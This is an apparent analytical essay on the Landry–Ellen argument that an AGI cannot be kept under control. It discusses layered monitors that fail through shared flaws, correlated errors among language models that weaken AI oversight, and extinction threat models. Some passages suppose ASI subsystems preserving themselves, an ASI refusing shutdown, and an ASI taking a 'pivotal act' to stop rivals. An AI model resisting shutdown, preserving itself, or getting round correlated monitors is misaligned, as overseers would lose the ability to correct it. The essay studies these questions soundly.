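An error-correcting code can work only if there is a correct pattern to restore. A file has such a pattern, but a skill the system has just learned or a factory arrangement nobody has tried does not. A checksum shows whether a new program is the one the system meant to install, but not whether the program is safe.

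Landry wrote a separate page on error correction after a physicist insisted that very good codes would solve the whole problem. In a later exchange, Landry called it a category error to apply such codes at every level of a system that keeps changing itself. Ellen reported that Landry had a "deep" and "productive" conversation with Anders Sandberg about the question, but did not say whether Sandberg agreed.

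The reply shows that error-correcting codes are not sufficient. They still greatly reduce random changes to stored code, which leaves learning, new designs and new connections as the main sources of variation. The system at least partly chooses changes of these kinds and could decline to make some of them. Landry and Ellen would answer that an AGI that stopped learning and adapting could not look after itself in a changing world.

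### Frozen goals in changing surroundings

An AGI might keep learning while one part of it stays fixed. Shulman acknowledged that error-correcting codes do not cover changes that come from learning, but pointed out that they allow the same programs to keep evaluating those changes for eons. The AGI could freeze the code that holds its goals, check it constantly, and use it to approve or reject changes to the rest of the system.

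Ellen and Landry criticised an earlier proposal by Shulman for self-copying space probes. The probes would spread as fast as possible and only later turn to producing welfare. Shulman estimated that the extra instructions might add one part in a billion to each probe's information. Landry doubted that such a small directive would survive a long expansion or steer the probes at the end of it, and compared it to one person trying to command 100,000 people all shouting in an auditorium.

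But size is a poor measure of control. The few lines of code that check a password can keep millions of users out of a system if there is no other way in. Landry's comparison fits only if the components can act without the directive's approval.

An experiment shows how much AI agents can change while their underlying model stays fixed. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave populations of 20 agents arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All the agents used the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. They earned money for each answer, and new agents replaced those that went bankrupt, using reworded versions of a successful agent's instructions. One market fined agents for wrong answers, and another charged them for each token, or fragment of text, they produced. The agents never learned the rules or how well they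 had done.

Over ten runs of each market, average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market where mistakes cost money. It fell from 37% to 10% in the market where text cost money, although nothing there rewarded wrong answers. Agents that wrote less were cheaper to run and also reasoned less. In eight of that market's ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder. In a third condition with random replacement, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. This increase was not statistically significant, but the rewording itself may have favoured more careful agents.

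So frozen code does not guarantee stable behaviour if selection acts on what surrounds it. But Pilgrim and colleagues built the variation and the market into the experiment, and nobody instructed the frozen model to protect accuracy. A fixed program that tested each new set of instructions on a few sums would have detected the collapse in accuracy. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on frozen goals when nothing checks behaviour against them, but it does not show whether a frozen program that tests changes and can reject them would work.

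Ellen's further objection to such an inspector is that flexible designs would multiply faster than rigid ones, so a single group that launched a less restricted version could overtake the rest. Recent experiments with self-copying programs give some evidence on both sides. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) built small language models that each produce a "genome", a text that is both the program for training the next model and its training data. Mistakes in producing the text act as mutations. In three successive generations of 20 offspring each, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, and every mutation was fatal. After Hintze added text that the program never runs, one harmless mutation appeared and passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring.

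Hintze also found that selection lowers mutation rates, because most mutations with any effect are harmful. A language model can reduce its rate to zero, which no organism can do, by copying its own file exactly, but it then stops evolving. Hintze's finding is evidence against Ellen's expectation that selection favors flexibility, at least when changes are random. An AGI's changes would often be deliberate improvements, which could bring benefits much sooner. In other runs, only part of the genome affected success. Selection improved that part while the rest drifted, much as Landry fears would happen to a directive that doesn't help a probe spread. Hintze's genomes had no error-correcting codes, which could have prevented the drift.

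Exact copying can help selection. In Harris's model, fitness does not always rise when AIs design their successors, and it can fall to zero. But it is certain to approach the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of starting a line of faithful copies. Those copies preserve each improvement while other descendants vary. Reliable copying therefore stops evolution only if it applies to everything that matters for reproduction.

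### Who controls the copying

Boudry and Friederich think the most important question is who decides what reproduces. Dog breeders have produced many gentle and obedient breeds by seldom letting aggressive dogs breed. That process meets Lewontin's conditions and still favours the traits breeders want. People likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release, so they can select against selfishness. But people can also breed fighting dogs and build military AI, so domestication does not guarantee safety.

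Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs which "go feral", competing and reproducing without supervision, would be a grave danger. But they doubt that selection would be blind even then, because superintelligent AIs would probably plan their own development. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry discusses a new paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who distinguish "breeder" scenarios from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Boudry thinks ecosystem scenarios are further away than the three researchers suggest.

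The AGI in Landry and Ellen's argument by definition makes all its own parts without people, but it could still choose which of its components to reproduce, as a breeder does with animals. Ellen doubts that such planning can replace selection, because a designer works on a few chosen features while selection acts on every physical interaction a thing has. For example, engineers designed the camera far faster than evolution produced the eye, but a camera does not heal or clean itself as an eye does.

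Breeders sometimes miss harmful traits. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. Farmers could discard those varieties because the poison was noticeable. An AGI that bred its own components could likewise remove harmful variants only if it noticed the harm in time.

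## Whether correction can keep pace with selection

Landry and Ellen expect an AGI to notice too little of this harm. Selection acts on any physical effect that helps a component last or multiply, even if no sensor registers it, but the system can correct only effects that it can detect, model, evaluate and reverse. Ellen calls this a "fundamental inequality" and argues that the gap widens as the machine grows. A more intelligent machine needs more components, and the number of ways they can affect each other and their surroundings rises faster than the number of components.

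The arithmetic partly supports that last step. Ten components form 45 possible pairs, and 1,000 components form 499,500. But engineers can stop most pairs from interacting with walls, standard interfaces and separate power supplies. If each component interacts with at most ten others, 1,000 components have no more than 5,000 interacting pairs, and doubling the components only doubles that limit. Checking could keep up if each new component came with its own checker. Ellen expects effects to cross such boundaries, and some would, since heat, chemicals and newly learned code can spread in unplanned ways. How many would cross depends on the design, which a count of possible interactions doesn't take into account.

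### What correction has to cover

A very large gap between the effects a machine has and the effects it tracks would not show that correction fails. Suppose a machine has a million kinds of effect and tracks 1,000 of them. If only ten kinds could both help a variant spread and endanger people, the machine's safety depends on whether those ten are among the 1,000. If they are, the other 999,000 could go untracked without killing anyone.

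The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, published in 1956, is a precise version of this kind of limit. Suppose a regulator has ten possible responses to 1,000 possible disturbances, and no single response turns two different disturbances into the same outcome. Each outcome can result from at most ten disturbances, one for each response, so the regulator cannot confine the results to fewer than 100 outcomes, however intelligent it is. But this limit endangers people only if fewer than 100 of the possible outcomes are survivable. It also depends on different disturbances leading to different outcomes, whereas countless arrangements of air molecules are equally breathable.

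A harmful variant also has to become common before selection can do what Landry and Ellen fear, and its spread could help expose it. An AGI could keep an inventory of its parts and programs and investigate anything that multiplied faster than planned, even if it didn't know why. An inventory would be less useful against co-option, because existing parts can take on a new function while their numbers stay the same.

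Ellen places the burden of proof on critics, who would first have to show that the forces of selection are simple enough for the machine to model. Mitchell Porter, the LessWrong commenter who had raised the toilet-training comparison, thought it would be easy to describe toy worlds where correction wins, and asked what feature of the real world would defeat every possible mind. Ellen answered that control has fundamental limits and that selection acts on whatever lies beyond them. Another reader said this seemed "more asserted than proven", and Ellen restated the argument at greater length. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter on *The Control Problem* objected that powerful aligned agents would steer toward good outcomes instead of leaving them to selection. Ellen replied that this presumes an ability that, according to the post, an AGI could not have.

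Ellen gave a more informative answer to a critic who asked why failures should build up at all. The critic noted that failures in chip factories do not build up to the point of killing everyone there, because people and automated systems notice and correct them. Ellen accepted this but argued that deliberate correction is only part of the explanation. Factories also depend on workers, suppliers and a surrounding economy, and people stop working at plants that harm too many of them. A self-sufficient AGI would lose that pressure and have only its control mechanisms. This is a good reason not to use the safety record of human industry as a measure of what deliberate correction could achieve alone.

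### Petillo's formula

In January 2025, during a long exchange below the summary of the argument, Petillo wrote the comparison as a formula:

y = x^a − x^b

Here *x* is the AI's capability and *y* is its effect on the world, where positive values are good. The exponent *a* sets how fast the control system's power grows with capability, and *b* sets how fast the amount it has to control grows. Suppose *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.5. At *x* = 0.25 the effect is 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125, which is slightly good. At *x* = 4 it is 4 − 8 = −4, and it keeps getting worse as capability rises.

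Petillo inferred from this that whenever *b* exceeds *a*, an AI does good only while *x* is below 1, and that an AI that weak could not avert disaster, for example by stopping others from building dangerous AI.

The formula assumes that *b* exceeds *a*. Petillo expects this because of an argument in *Lenses of Control*, which treats the control system as a small part of the AI and the AI as a small part of the world. Before releasing a new technology, the control system would have to predict how the whole world would settle afterwards, including how the changed world would alter the AI's own learning and values. Petillo accepted that an AI could reliably move a chair, but thought this much larger problem would grow beyond what any controller could handle. Petillo hoped to justify the claim in a future post and said the mathematics behind it, which involves control theory, was too complex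 to follow.

The threshold is at *x* = 1 only because the formula has no constants, and nothing defines a unit of capability. If the first term is multiplied by 1,000, the formula becomes *y* = 1,000*x* − *x*^1.5, and the effect stays positive until *x* reaches 1,000,000. If the terms have constants *c* and *d*, the threshold is (*c*/*d*)^(1/(*b* − *a*)), so a small difference between the exponents can make it extremely high. With the same factor of 1,000 and a difference of 0.1, it would be 10³⁰. So even if control grows more slowly than the need for it, an AI might do everything people want at a capability far below the threshold.

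### Layered defences and shared causes

Petillo offered the formula while answering Dakara, a LessWrong commenter who doubted that selection could overcome a well-defended ASI. Dakara proposed 100 layers of defence. If one became corrupted, the other 99 would report it and the ASI would replace it, so selection would have to defeat all 100 at once. Dakara later added monitors that check each other and vote on repairs, which would fail only if half of them malfunctioned together. In another version, the ASI had 100 parts, and only one could learn anything new at a time. If that part proposed something harmful, the others would delete and replace it.

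Doctors use a similar method against HIV. The virus quickly evolves resistance to a single drug, so doctors prescribe several at once. A mutant that resists one drug gains little while the others still work. But if a patient keeps missing doses, resistance can build up one step at a time. Dakara's layers would likewise depend on the ASI promptly replacing any that become corrupted.

Petillo agreed that such a system would probably stop human hackers, but replied that greater intelligence brings greater complexity, which increases the control system's burden faster than its capacity. Landry argued that the defences would have to gain power even faster than the ASI, and that their mistakes would become more dangerous as they grew more powerful.

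The chance that every layer fails also depends heavily on whether the layers fail independently. If 100 layers each have a 1% chance of failing independently, the probability that all of them fail is 10⁻²⁰⁰. But if a shared cause, such as a flaw in the concept of harm that every layer uses, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disabling them all, the probability of total failure cannot fall below that, however many layers the ASI adds. Three layers would reduce the risk from independent failures to one in a million, so the other 97 would barely reduce the total risk.

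John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in 1986. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program for an imaginary missile-defence system, all from the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as expected if failures were independent. Different programmers had made similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem. Even so, no more than eight versions failed together, so a majority vote among all 27 would have been right every time.

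Language models also share mistakes. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Shashwat Goel, Joschka Strüber and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. The problem might be even worse for an ASI that designed all its own monitors.

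Shared causes make it hard to guarantee safety, but they do not make disaster certain within the period Landry and Ellen have in mind. If the 1 in 10,000 chance of total failure applied every year, the risk would be about 5% over 500 years and would reach 50% after almost 7,000 years. Few people would accept a 5% risk of extinction, but disaster would be nearly certain within 500 years only if the shared weakness were much larger or selection kept widening it. Selection could widen it if variants that got past every layer survived and multiplied.

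### Stopping before control fails

Dakara also argued that if complexity outruns control, an aligned ASI could stop increasing its intelligence or make itself simpler. Petillo replied that people would build an AGI to do very large things, such as preventing ecological collapse, so it would need a minimum level of complexity. Petillo also thought the difficulty came from learning, because a system changes as it learns, and without learning "you aren't left with much".

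Petillo also answered that if one AI holds back, somebody else may build a competitor that does not, and the careful one becomes irrelevant. Dakara thought an aligned ASI should then carry out a pivotal act, a decisive step that would stop anyone from building a rival. Petillo said that this would force the ASI to trade its integrity for power. Landry called the idea a fairy tale in which a white knight always saves the day.

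Competition is a serious practical problem, but it differs from the one in step 5 of Petillo's chain. If a restrained ASI would be safe in a world without rivals, control is possible for at least some ASIs, and the danger comes from other developers' choices.

Dakara challenged the timescale most directly with the example of an ASI that spends 20 years giving humanity useful technology and then destroys itself. It would need to preserve its values only for those 20 years. Because selection compounds, a deadline can help a lot. The uncorrected variant in the earlier example, with its 5% monthly advantage, would make up only about 0.03% of the population after ten years and 11% after 20. But a 20-year limit would come too late for a variant that doubled every month, which would pass half the population in less than two years.

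Landry objected that there might be several ASIs, one of which might refuse to shut down, and that a single ASI might contain subsystems that preserve themselves. Dakara answered that the first ASI would prevent others and could remove any subsystem that resisted. Another commenter had earlier told Petillo that an aligned ASI would shut itself down if it discovered that the thesis was true. Petillo replied that an ASI inside a laboratory might need only to persuade its operators to stop, but that after it had spread across the world, trying to shut down could give an immediate advantage to the components that were hardest to switch off. A planned shutdown would therefore work best if the ASI never spread that far, which would also limit how much it could do for people.

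Dakara and Landry also disagreed about the standard. Dakara compared a world with an ASI to a world without one, since people would face dangers they cannot predict there too. If humanity would die out in 50 years without an ASI and in a trillion years with one, Dakara would call alignment "enough". Landry replied that a single mistake by something so powerful could kill everyone, and that the ASI's existence would do net harm. Dakara's comparison is the better test of whether building an ASI is worthwhile, but it requires estimates of the risk with and without one, which neither of them had.

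Landry eventually found Dakara's ideas too fanciful to answer seriously. Petillo accepted that an ASI's values and security systems would pull it toward safety, and called the strength of this pull relative to the destructive forces a "relevant crux". Petillo and Dakara ended up agreeing that researchers should investigate how both forces scale with complexity instead of assuming the answer.

### Restraint as an instinct or a culture

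Porter made the same comparison using human behaviour. People and societies often resist strong incentives, sometimes for many generations. Porter's example was India, where most Hindus have never accepted killing cows for meat, although the meat would be useful. Similarly, an individual AI could have an instinct against pollution, and a civilisation of AIs could have a culture that forbids exploiting the living world. Porter agreed that machines' physical needs create a real pressure, but saw no reason why it must overcome every opposing pressure.

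Ellen replied that Hinduism is about 4,000 years old, while humans evolved over millions of years. Ellen also argued that cows and people are both mammals, need almost the same conditions and can benefit each other, none of which would be true of machines and people. Some people in India do slaughter cows, Ellen added, and machines would need almost perfect collective restraint, because even a small group of defectors could keep growing until it killed everyone.

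The point about shared needs, like Ellen's reply about toilet training, shows only that restraint wouldn't arise on its own. The point about time is weaker, because the Indian custom has lasted several times longer than Landry's 500 years. Ellen could answer that generations matter more than years. Four thousand years is about 160 human generations, while machinery that replaced itself every month would go through 6,000 generations in 500 years.

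Near-universal restraint is necessary only if nothing stops the defectors. Most Indian states have laws against slaughtering cows, so the custom of sparing them does not rely on everyone choosing to follow it. A machine civilisation could police its members too, as long as it found defectors while they were still few. Porter suggested that superhuman robustness might make failures so rare that nobody would expect one even over geological time. That would again depend on how independently the safeguards failed.

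### The status of the proof

Landry has set out the reasoning in a mix of computer programs and precise analytical language that other researchers cannot easily check. *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, a call for volunteers for a project led by Ellen, acknowledges that no theorem in mathematical notation yet proves uncontainability from sound premises. The project aimed to produce one.

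It started from a toy model that Landry distilled over five conversations with Anders Sandberg. The model represents the AGI and its alignment system as functions that turn strings of bits into other strings. Each function has a circuit complexity, roughly the number of basic logical operations it requires, and a "hashiness", which is how thoroughly it mixes information. The name comes from cryptographic hash functions, where changing one bit of the input changes the output unpredictably. If an AGI's effects on the world were like this, lethal and harmless actions would be so thoroughly mixed together that a simpler control system could not tell them apart.

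The model at least puts the inequality in a form that mathematicians could prove or refute. Applying the result would still require evidence about how hash-like an AGI's effects are. Engineers usually prefer designs in which small changes have small effects, so a proof would also have to show that nobody could make a useful AGI with such a design. The proof would cover only uncontainability, the weaker of Ellen's two claims. The project left the argument that selection converges on extinction for later work.

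Even the simplified model took eight hours of conversation to convey to Sandberg, according to the call for volunteers. Volunteers are asked not to look for flaws until they understand the model, and are told that good evidence that the effort will be worthwhile cannot be offered in advance. Ellen has found that discussions usually fail unless the other person spends at least a fifth as much time on the argument as Ellen spends explaining it. When someone asked for a short, concrete and fully specified version, Ellen replied that a simple toy model would not be fully specified, while a fully specified argument would overwhelm readers. But mathematicians often use toy models because they can fully specify a simple model.

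Critics have been harsh about the argument's rigour. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, read some of Landry's writing and thought that scientists would "probably consider this writing to be crankery". Another critic objected to the unusual use of words like "proof" and "theorem", and to the argument's roots in Landry's 517-page book of metaphysics. This critic did not expect a paper written with Sandberg to be crankery, but wanted people to stop accepting claims of proof without seeing solid arguments. Ellen replied that Christiano had misread a statement of the conclusion and then dismissed the whole project. Ellen also denied ever claiming a mathematical proof and said the team now writes "formal reasoning" instead. An unfamiliar style does not make an argument wrong, and Sandberg's involvement suggests that at least part of this one deserves attention, but that involvement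 cannot replace a proof that others can check.

Ellen has compared the hoped-for result to the CAP theorem in computer science, which shows that a database spread over several computers cannot always give consistent answers and respond to every request if the network may fail. Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved the theorem in 2002 from exact definitions of each property, but "enough control to keep humans alive" has no comparable definition yet.

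Published work on the limits of control mostly supports weaker conclusions than Landry and Ellen's. Yampolskiy (2022) argues in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that advanced AI cannot be "fully" controlled, but an AI could escape full control without ever pushing conditions outside the range people need. *The Control Problem* also quotes Yampolskiy's 2021 observation that nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem can be solved. The lack of either is a reason for caution about building AGI, but it does not make Landry and Ellen's conclusion more likely.

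Some formal work has continued. Researchers including Landry, Sandberg and Yampolskiy planned to meet at the University of Louisville in June 2025 for the *Limits to Control Workshop*. Sandberg's talk on theoretical limits was subtitled "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" The programme listed a forthcoming paper on control limits by Sandberg, Aybars Kocoglu and Thibaud Veron, which they do not appear to have published. Harris's 2026 theorems cover selection among AIs that design their successors, but not how the control such a system would need compares with the control it could have.
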